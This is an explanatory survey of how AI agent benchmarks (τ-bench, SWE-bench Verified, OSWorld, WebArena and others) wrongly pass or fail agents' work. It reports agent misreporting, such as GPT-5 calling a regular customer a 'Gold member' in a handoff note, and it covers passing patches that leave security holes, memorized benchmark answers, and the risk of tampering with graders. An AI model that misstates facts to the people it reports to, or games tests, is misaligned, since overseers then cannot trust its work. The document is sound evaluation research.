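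$$U' = U \cdot I_1 \cdot I_2 \cdots I_6$$

Here $U$ is 1 if τ-bench passed the run, and each $I$ is 1 if the judge found no violation of that condition. If a passing run has even one violation, $U'$ is zero and the run counts as a corrupt success. The last column of the table can be calculated from the two before it.

| Agent | Tasks | Passed τ-bench | Passed without a violation | Passes with a violation |
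|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra conditions change how the models rank. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 is ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking by τ-bench's own score but behind it once violations count. Counting violations also lowers measured consistency, with GPT-5's pass^4 on the same tasks falling from 58% to 24%.

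Some of the violations would cause real trouble. In one run, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human who took over the case. The run passed because the database was unchanged. In another run, Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a customer correctly but told him his connecting flight left at 5 p.m., when it left at 11 p.m.

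Others look harmless. The judge marked Kimi-K2-Thinking down because it said that basic economy tickets can't be changed but didn't mention that the customer could upgrade the cabin. The method counts this omission the same as the wrong departure time. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores severity, so the 27–78% figure is not the share of customers who would have been harmed.

It also depends on an LLM judge. People confirmed 134 of 150 sampled judgments, and 94–95% of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline runs. This is good evidence that most of the reported violations exist, but much weaker evidence about violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and gave itself the lowest violation rate. That rate may be accurate, since GPT-5 had the highest success rate too, but a judge from another company would have made the comparison more reliable.

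One of the 131 cases reveals a problem in τ-bench itself. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered her a new booking instead, which she accepted. The simulated customer's acceptance also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the run ended before the agent could make the booking, and it passed. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed, because the task's overly strict frame condition required the database to stay unchanged.

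### Grading the request log

Some procedural rules can be checked without a judge, because a breach shows up in the requests an agent sends to other software. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has 33 tasks built around items that an agent receives from one service and must pass on intact and in time. A typical item is a temporary download link, which expires after a set period and contains a signature that becomes invalid if the agent changes a single character.

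Suppose a service issues an item $o$ at time $t_0$ and the item stays valid for a period $d$. The agent later submits $o'$ at time $t'$. It meets the contract for that item if

$$t_0 \le t' < t_0 + d \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(o') = h(o)$$

For every item in the task, the agent must meet both conditions: the first is freshness and the second is exact content, where $h$ is the SHA-256 hash function. A simulated clock makes the timing repeatable. The grader reads only the test server's request log, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have used a fresh link.

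An agent can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, an agent that fetches a new link avoids the expired one, but may still cut off the end of the new link when copying it. Of the 33 tasks, 24 test both conditions.

Wang and colleagues ran the reference solutions on ten variants of every task, and all 330 runs passed. Of the 38 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 77 passes in 99 runs. GPT-5.2 had 74, a difference too small to rank the two. GPT-5.1 had only 48, compared with 70 for the older GPT-5, and its additional failures mostly concerned content. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

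These strict conditions are justified because a real storage service would also reject an expired or altered link. A few others are more debatable. For instance, an agent fails if it uses a shortcut instead of the intended sequence of requests, which is close to grading how the agent did the task rather than the result.

Log checks could also catch some of the faults that Cao and colleagues needed a judge to find. The "Gold member" note was part of a tool call, so a program could have compared it with the customer's profile. The wrong departure time appeared only in the agent's message to the customer, so a program would have to understand ordinary prose to catch it.

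### What extra conditions cost

Every condition added to a contract is another way to reject correct work, and the risk is greater when the rules behind the condition are unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found 15 ambiguities in τ²-bench's written airline policy and two in its written shop policy.

The airline's policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but lets any customer change cabin. It doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, or whether an agent may make a forbidden change by canceling the ticket and booking a new one. A sensible employee could answer either way, or ask a supervisor, but the benchmark accepts only the answer its annotator chose.

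Seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on such a point. GPT-5 passed 32% of its runs on those seven and 64.5% on the rest, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each did only about five points worse on the seven. Cao argues that if the seven tasks were simply harder, the strongest model would not have the largest drop, so ambiguity must be the cause. With only 28 runs per model on these tasks, the scores are suggestive evidence at best, but the gap in the policy is clear from its text.

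The two ambiguities in the shop's policy caused no problems because the shop's software resolves them. Once an agent has modified an order, the tools block any further change, so it doesn't matter whether the policy allows a modified order to be cancelled. The airline's tools, however, allow both the upgrade and the later flight change, and the airline's policy warns that the tools don't check whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation.

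τ³-bench revised all seven tasks, among 29 airline tasks that it changed. According to Cao, it did so by editing the customer's instructions or the expected actions and left the policy alone. One task now expects the agent to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, and another expects it to refuse the same maneuver. One more sentence in the policy would have settled both.

This also weakens the corrupt-success figures somewhat. Cao led that study too, and both studies used the same three models, four attempts per task and, judging by the success rates, apparently the same airline runs. The GPT-5 judge had to apply a policy with at least 15 unclear points. Policy breaches were the most common fault in GPT-5's airline passes, making up 35% of the errors found, and some may have been reasonable readings of an unclear rule.

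Zhang and colleagues report that no τ²-bench grader in their audit rejected a correct variant of the reference solution. But their variants only added something harmless, such as an extra lookup. They did not test different valid ways of solving the customer's problem, which Cao found can be wrongly rejected.

In graders written by people, leniency seems to be the more common fault. Zhang and colleagues also had an AI agent look for defects in the graders of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived a challenge by another AI agent, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. As with the duplicate payment request, one grader for a genetics task ignored wrongly reported genes, so an agent lost nothing by adding false findings to the correct ones.

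Graders written by language models tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct work. When Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write graders for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, their best setup rejected the empty run on every task but accepted the reference solution on only 52%. LLM judges can also be inconsistent. On MCP-Atlas, which uses one judge for all 500 tasks, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it scored the same answer twice, and it rejected 47 correct paraphrases.

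Some evaluators leave out doubtful tasks instead of repairing them. The *Benchmark* page of Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, lists 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictions with the policy. HAL bases its main results on the other 26. This removes known errors, but makes each remaining task worth almost four percentage points of the score.

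*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes one way to find such tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read the transcript of a failed run together with the policy and the answer key. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent followed the policy, reasonably met the customer's request, and failed because of a fault in the task's specification. Because this method examines only failed runs, it can uncover false fails but not false passes such as the fourth payment request.

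## SWE-bench Verified: hidden tests that accept wrong patches and reject right ones

A grader can check a refund by looking up its record, but it has to run a repaired program to judge it, and it can't try every possible input. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, relies on tests that developers wrote while fixing real software. They meant to check one particular fix, and had no reason to expect that their tests would later be used to judge thousands of others.

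### Two kinds of hidden test

SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. In each case, a user had filed a problem report, called an issue, and a developer had fixed the problem with a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the main code. The agent receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to that code. It sees neither the tests nor the developer's fix, which serves as the reference solution.

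After the run, the grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference solution. The pass-to-pass tests pass on both and are meant to catch damage to the rest of the program. A patch must pass every test in both sets.

The fail-to-pass tests check that a patch fixes the issue (a postcondition), and the pass-to-pass tests check that it doesn't break what already worked (a frame condition). Both cover only the cases somebody wrote a test for, so a wrong patch can pass. The tests can also reject a correct patch that differs from the reference solution.

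In an invented example, an app splits restaurant bills with a function that takes the total in cents and the number of people. A user reports that $10.00 split three ways gives three shares of $3.33, and asks for shares that add up to the total. The developer's fix gives leftover cents to the first people on the list. The fail-to-pass test requires 1,000 cents to give exactly 334, 333 and 333, and the pass-to-pass test requires 900 cents to give 300 each.

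| Version | 900 cents | 1,000 cents | 2,000 cents (no test) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 333 | 666, 666, 666 | fail |
| Reference solution | 300, 300, 300 | 334, 333, 333 | 667, 667, 666 | pass |
| Wrong fix | 300, 300, 300 | 334, 333, 333 | 667, 666, 666 | pass |
| Right fix | 300, 300, 300 | 333, 333, 334 | 666, 667, 667 | fail |

The wrong fix adds a single cent to the first share whenever the division leaves a remainder, so it still loses a cent on a $20.00 bill, where the remainder is two. The right fix gives the leftover cents to the last people on the list, and its shares always add up. It fails because the test requires the extra cent to be in a specific place, which the issue never mentioned. A test that tried many totals, and checked only that the shares added up and differed by at most one cent, would reject the wrong fix and accept the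 right one.

### 93 developers screen the tasks

OpenAI suspected that SWE-bench was making agents look worse than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers with Python experience screened 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue explained the problem well enough and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A task was discarded if any developer gave it a 2 or 3.

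The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

In one discarded task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores one of its options and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires the function to warn that the option is deprecated, in wording the developers agreed on in the pull request discussion. An agent would fail if it made the option work, or if it guessed that a warning was needed but worded it differently.

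The 61.1% figure probably overstates how common unfair tests were. One objection from three developers was enough to discard a task, so if each developer wrongly objected to one sound task in five, about half of the sound tasks would be lost ($1 - 0.8^3 \approx 0.49$). OpenAI accepted such losses to be confident in the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best result rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but agents also did better on tasks of the same estimated difficulty, which is consistent with the screening having removed impossible tasks.

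However, the screening gave developers no rating for tests that might accept wrong patches, so they could only mention such a problem in a free-text comment.

### UTBoost looks for wrong patches that passed

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for those tests. They had GPT-4o read the issue, the existing tests and the code, choose where to add tests, and write them. They then ran the new tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked the case by hand.

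Researchers found 26 tasks among the 500 with tests too weak to stop wrong patches. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. In one task, the plotting library seaborn has to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test uses data with missing values in both x and y. A patch from an IBM agent removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the results differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x has a missing value.

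Some false passes came from the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs rather than from the tests. SWE-bench uses these text logs to determine which tests passed, but the software sometimes mistook a comment in a log for a test name. This left wrong entries in the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. When Yu and colleagues repaired the log reader, 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong. Together, the new tests and the repair exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified.

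After these corrections, 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard changed rank. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0% and devlo second with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost credit for seven patches and devlo for three, which left them tied at 53.6%. None of the top ten lost more than 1.4 percentage points, so the corrections changed the ranking mainly because the scores were so close, and would hardly have changed anyone's view of what agents could do in 2024.

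The count of 26 is a minimum. The method needs at least one passing patch to compare with the reference solution, and agents had solved only 81.6% of the tasks by then. It also depends on GPT-4o producing a case that exposes the error.

### OpenAI retires the benchmark

By early 2026, the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every problem they reported.

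They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which works out at 82:

- In 35.5%, the tests demand details of the code that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI calls these tests narrow. One task asks for the code checker pylint to read Python's type annotations, and its tests import a function named "get_annotation". A patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails before the tests can examine what it does.
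- In 18.8%, the tests cover additional behavior that the issue doesn't mention, and OpenAI calls them wide. A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues at once. The agent receives one of them, and the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% have various other faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI checked, which it had picked because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, close to where progress had slowed.

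Two years earlier, when GPT-4o failed two thirds of the tasks, these 82 faulty tasks could account for at most a quarter of its failures. For a model that scores 80.9%, they could account for up to 86%. A benchmark can therefore become less informative as models improve, even if its tests stay the same.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that look impossible, and OpenAI found a likely explanation in the model's written reasoning. On a task for the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and added it.

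To see how widespread such memorization was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's ID.

Narrow tests make this kind of memory especially useful. A model that remembers the fix already knows the function name a test requires, so it can pass where an equally skilled model that has never seen the fix would have to guess. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page but still presents results on 484 of its tasks.

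OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated those tasks and judged 200 to be broken. Engineers reviewed them separately, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

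If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from lucky guesses or from memory. Others were possible because the tests were too weak, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

### What maintainers think of passing patches

Even good tests check only how code behaves. A project's maintainers also have to read the code, fit it into the rest of the codebase, and change it years later.

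METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how far the two standards differ. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest to review 296 patches for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, and 265 of them had passed the hidden tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

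The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches and, judging by METR's published averages, somewhat under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. METR uses the human figure to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency and concludes that they would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches.

Maintainers who rejected a patch chose among three main reasons: it didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. A patch with either of the first two faults is a false pass. A patch that works but ignores the project's conventions meets the benchmark's requirements, so its rejection doesn't reveal an error in the tests, though a maintainer still has to rewrite it or send it back.

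METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage in having only one attempt, since human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. Models newer than those it studied may also write tidier code.

METR found little sign of tests rejecting correct patches. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may come from sampling, since METR sampled failures by models whose patches still had plenty of ordinary bugs, while OpenAI examined the tasks that a stronger model repeatedly failed.

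### Patches that pass the tests and leave a security hole

Ordinary tests are particularly likely to miss security faults because they usually use the kind of input a normal user would supply, while attackers look for input that nobody expected.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, gave 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks. In some tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in others it had to repair a known vulnerability in a real project. An agent that left the code vulnerable had therefore not done what it was asked. The study produced 1,030 usable runs.

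Each patch went through four checks. The code had to parse and pass the available functional tests. A program called Bandit then searched it for known security flaws, and a scoring formula looked for dangerous combinations, such as user input that reaches a system command. If a patch passed the functional checks but failed either security check, a researcher examined it by hand. The researcher confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of all runs.

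In one of them, a program built a system command from outside input, which lets an attacker inject commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed the tests, which used only harmless inputs.

In 48.2% of the failures, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 21.2% it added a protection that was too weak, and in the remaining 30.6% it introduced a new vulnerability.

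The rate is weak evidence about current agents, because every framework used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It is also probably too low for that model, since nobody reviewed the patches that passed both security checks. Some frameworks include a second agent that reviews the first one's code, but Bai and colleagues found that these reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. All the agents in a framework ran on the same model, so the reviewer may have tended to miss the same flaws as the first agent.

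### FrontierCode: would a maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* describes tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers for projects they maintain, with over 40 hours of work on each task. These maintainers decide what a patch needs before they would merge it, and the grading combines tests with a rubric that covers matters such as style and whether the patch stays in scope.

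Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks larger and the conditions stricter. A patch scores zero if it fails any condition marked as blocking. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum over the rubric. Many of the new conditions concern thoroughness. For example, an issue may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighboring part, and the agent should find and fix both.

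When the benchmark came out in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The best score so far is 49.1%, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports for Claude Fable 5.2. A patch can earn partial credit, so 49.1% is not the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

The stricter version also separates the models more. Between version 1.1 and version 2.0, Opus 5.5's score fell by about nine points and Kimi K3's by more than 26, from 44.2% to 17.7%. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the conditions and how much from the larger tasks.

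Thoroughness conditions risk rejecting correct patches, as SWE-bench's hidden tests did, because the prompt doesn't state them. Unlike the function name in the pylint task, they are supposed to be requirements that a careful programmer could infer from the code. That is true of a second copy of the same bug, but other cases will be less clear, and METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition reduces the problem by setting the conditions in advance and reviewing them repeatedly. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the patch the real project merged, partly because repeated review uncovered overlooked cases.

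There is little outside evidence yet on how well this works. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels the previous version "Not enough info".

### Turning a counterexample into a test

SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 SWE-bench-style tasks for training coding agents, and its hidden tests determine which patches earn a reward. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited the collection and released 1,087 of its tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did most of the auditing, but a model's opinion alone never counted as proof of an error.

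To find false passes, both models judge a patch that has passed the tests, without seeing the tests or the reference solution. If both consider it wrong, the audit also requires a counterexample, a short program whose output is the same on the old code and the reference solution but different on the patch. Such a program proves that the patch changed behavior that the reference solution left alone.

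The counterexample can then become a new test. Zhang and colleagues kept a test only if the reference solution and every other patch they had not confirmed as wrong passed it. Requiring the other patches to pass keeps a new test from rejecting solutions that merely differ from the reference. They kept 493 new tests for 143 tasks.

By this rule, 26.1% of the 1,854 different patches that had passed the original tests were false passes. When two of the researchers checked 15 of them without knowing the verdicts, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12, so the share of real errors may be closer to a fifth. But the rule also misses patches that are merely incomplete. It would miss the wrong fix for the restaurant bill, because the old code also gets $20.00 wrong and the fix doesn't break any input that the old code handled correctly.

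The new tests caught only about a quarter of the false passes. A counterexample exposes the mistake in a particular patch, but the next wrong patch may well contain a different mistake. Adding these tests also made no detectable difference to a small model's performance after training.

The audit also looks for tests that reject correct patches. When either model flags a test as possibly requiring something the issue doesn't state, an AI agent writes a patch that follows the issue but differs on that detail. If the tests reject the patch and the models judge it a reasonable reading of the issue, the audit counts the task as faulty. It found this fault in 1,091 of 2,001 tasks. In one training set, 74% of the tasks that a small model had never solved had a fault of this kind that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

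Tasks are repaired by adding the missing requirement to the issue and leaving the tests unchanged. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the small model's passes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit. The bill-splitting task would be easy to repair because it needs only the sentence "leftover cents go to the first people on the list". Training on the audited tasks instead of the originals raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points.

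### More tests, human review, or both

Adding tests can reduce only the number of wrong patches accepted, because an added test never turns a fail into a pass. If a benchmark's tests reject correct patches, it needs looser tests or clearer issues, and someone has to decide what the issue should have said.

Additional tests are cheap, though. Yu and colleagues paid about $1.60 per task for GPT-4o, or roughly $800 for all 500 tasks, and running everything took 300 hours of computing. Each test can then be reused on later patches at almost no cost. The main danger is that tests modeled on the reference solution copy its accidental details. A new test that required 2,000 cents to be split into 667, 667 and 666 would catch the wrong fix but again reject the right one.

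Random testing avoids this where there is a trusted way to compute the right answer, which most software lacks. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) uses a numerical computing library whose tests run operations on random data and usually compare the results with PyTorch's. Those tests cover only existing functions. For new features, the agent writes its own tests and has to pass them, so Yan and Kjolstad warn that a pass doesn't show that the feature is complete.

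How much work human review takes depends on what people are reviewing. METR's maintainers judged patches, and would have to judge new ones for every new model. Tasks need to be reviewed only once, but that is still a lot of work. OpenAI's 2024 screening took more than 5,000 ratings, and its 2026 audit took at least 828 reviews for 138 tasks. At FrontierCode's rate of 40 hours per task, a hundred tasks would take one person about two years of working time.

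Human reviewers also miss faults. The 93 developers let through the 26 tasks with weak tests and the 82 that OpenAI later found faulty. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the AI investigators missed more than the engineers did, and reported weak tests as the main fault less than half as often.

The two methods work best in sequence. A program can run thousands of patches and find one where the tests and the reference solution conflict with a reasonable reading of the issue. A person can then quickly settle a concrete question, such as whether a bill-splitting function should fail for giving the extra cent to the last person instead of the first. Yu and colleagues worked roughly this way. Zhang and colleagues had models make most of the final judgments and people check a sample, which is cheaper but, judging by those 15 patches, less reliable.

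Neither method helps if a model has memorized the answer or an agent can tamper with the software that grades it. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, to keep them out of training data, but outsiders can't check private tests. Yu and colleagues could find the 26 weak tasks only because SWE-bench had published its tests and the agents' patches.

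## Web and desktop benchmarks: correct work recorded as failure

OpenAI found many unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified, but it looked mainly at tasks that a strong model kept failing. In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled ordinary failures instead, auditing 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures for *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. The agents in these runs work in a browser or on a desktop, mostly by clicking and typing.

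### What each grader reads

OSWorld sets tasks in desktop programs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. A script written for the task then checks the machine's files, settings and applications.

WebArena gives the agent working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites. If the task is a question, the grader compares the agent's answer with an expected one. According to *WebArena* (2023), the grader requires identical text for some tasks and only certain phrases for others, and for some it uses a language model to check whether the answers match. If the task is to change something, the grader checks the page's address or contents, or the site's database. VisualWebArena works similarly but adds tasks that depend on images.

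WorkArena's grader looks up the saved records in ServiceNow and compares their fields with the required values. AssistantBench sends the agent to the live web and compares its answer with a stored reference answer, which can go out of date.

### How Dong and colleagues chose and labeled the runs

The sample contains 57 OSWorld runs by three agents and 93 web runs from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a collection built to test LLM judges. Dong and colleagues shuffled the failures and drew evenly across agents and, in OSWorld, across application types. They set aside eight more runs to calibrate the labeling instructions.

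Each run received one of four labels: genuine failure, false fail, broken task or unclear. A task is broken if the agent has no fair chance to complete it, for example because the instructions are impossible to follow, the reference answer is out of date or the environment blocks the work.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet separately labeled all 150 runs from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They disagreed on 74, either about the verdict or why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then labeled those 74 runs and 30 of the others, without seeing the models' labels or each other's. If the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise, a majority vote decided. The other 46 runs, nearly a third of the sample, kept the models' shared label without a human check.

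### 23 wrong verdicts in 150

Dong and colleagues judged 15.3% of the verdicts to be wrong (95% interval: 10.4% to 22.0%). False fails made up 10.7% of the sample and broken tasks 4.7%.

| Benchmark | Runs | Genuine failures | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
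| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

In one false fail, a WebArena agent had to look through the top ten posts in a forum's books section and list those that recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five posts, but the grader rejected the answer. Dong and colleagues blame text matching for all five of WebArena's false fails. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark on the same websites, attributes such errors to vague instructions. Its own tasks specify the answer format, for example by telling the agent to give only the answer.

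When an AssistantBench agent searched for a place to eat, DuckDuckGo returned an error, and Google then showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Dong and colleagues count this as a broken task. Including such obstacles makes the benchmark's score depend partly on how strictly search engines were blocking bots that day, though one could argue that a useful web agent has to cope with them.

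In a clearer case, an OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage, but the folder where the virtual machine's operating system lists power supplies was empty. No agent could have read a charge level from it.

The 95% interval covers only sampling error, not the difficulty of judging the runs. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. Those runs include every case on which the models disagreed, so they were harder than average.

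Reviewers also need the agent's screenshots. When Dong and colleagues withheld them, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. If a benchmark published only text logs, outsiders would therefore miss many of these errors.

### Larger reviews of WebArena and OSWorld

WebArena's 21.7% comes from only 23 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 42%. In a larger study, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task version of WebArena. They used four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without a written guide to the procedure. People then checked all 468 failed runs and found that 47, or about 10%, were false fails.

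These errors distorted a comparison between settings. Without the guide, GPT-5.5 officially passed 49 tasks when it had 15 actions and 43 when it had 25, which made the extra actions look harmful. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 361 OSWorld tasks. Two reviewers agreed that the agent had done the task correctly in 34 of the roughly 159 runs recorded as failures, or 21%. One task asks the agent to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The script accepts "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", among others, but it rejected the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". Another agent was marked as failing because it switched Chrome to Korean with a typed command instead of through the menus.

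Some examples are less clear. In one task, the agent had to add a column to a table in columns A and B. It put the new column in D, but the script checked only C. Cui and colleagues blame the ambiguous instruction, though many people would call leaving column C empty a mistake. They were also testing their own automatic judge, which looks better if the official scripts are wrong.

### Why WorkArena had no false fails

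A ServiceNow form has a named field for each piece of information, and a WorkArena task typically specifies what to enter, so the grader doesn't have to interpret a sentence or anticipate every reasonable file name. The agent can reach the form by any route.

No errors in 24 runs is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tabulates the official graders' recall on Lù and colleagues' expert-labeled collection. Recall is the share of runs the experts considered successful that the grader also passed. It was 91.9% on WorkArena, 53.8% on WebArena and only 12.5% on AssistantBench.

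Structured records alone are not enough for accurate grading. On WorkArena++, which combines several such steps into longer tasks on the same platform, recall was 38.5%. WorkArena's own grader is also lenient in that it can miss changes to fields the task never mentioned.

### What went wrong in the 122 genuine failures

For each genuine failure, Dong and colleagues recorded the earliest mistake that made the run unsuccessful.

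| Mistake | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 |
| Kept planning without finding another approach | 20 |
| Departed from the task's instructions | 18 |
| Chose the wrong button, field or position | 9 |
| Stopped too early | 8 |
| Gave a tool invalid input or reached its limits | 6 |
| Relied on a feature that did not exist | 5 |
| Failed to check the result, or checked it wrongly | 4 |
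| Lost track of earlier information | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 14 |

The "verification and feedback" category covers repetition without effect, early stopping and missed checks, and accounts for 39.3% of the failures. Repetition makes up three quarters of that category. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

Early stopping and missed checks, the mistakes most likely to produce a false success, account for only 12 runs, or about 10%. An agent that keeps clicking the same button is more likely to run out of steps than to announce that it has finished. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could flag repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, but they haven't tested one. Such a program would have to allow for pages that are slow to load.

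These diagnoses are less reliable than the verdicts. The two models agreed more on whether a verdict was right (Cohen's kappa of 0.71) than on the cause of a failure (0.41). The web agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but newer ones still get stuck. When Gan and colleagues examined 102 failed runs by GPT-5.5, common faults included scrolling back and forth, answering too early and leaving forms unfinished.

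### Why the audit can't give a corrected success rate

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit could not detect false passes. Counting the false fails as passes would leave any false passes in a benchmark's score uncorrected.

Lù and colleagues also had experts label the runs that the official graders passed, and found that 83.8% were real successes. This figure, called precision, was 100% on WorkArena and 79.0% on WebArena.

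Suppose an agent completes 26 of 100 WebArena tasks. A grader with 53.8% recall and about 79% precision would pass 14 of those runs, fail the other 12, and also pass four runs that didn't do the task. The official score would be 18%. Someone who reviewed only the failures would add 12 and report 30%, although the true rate is 26%. Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so their corrected counts may also be too high.

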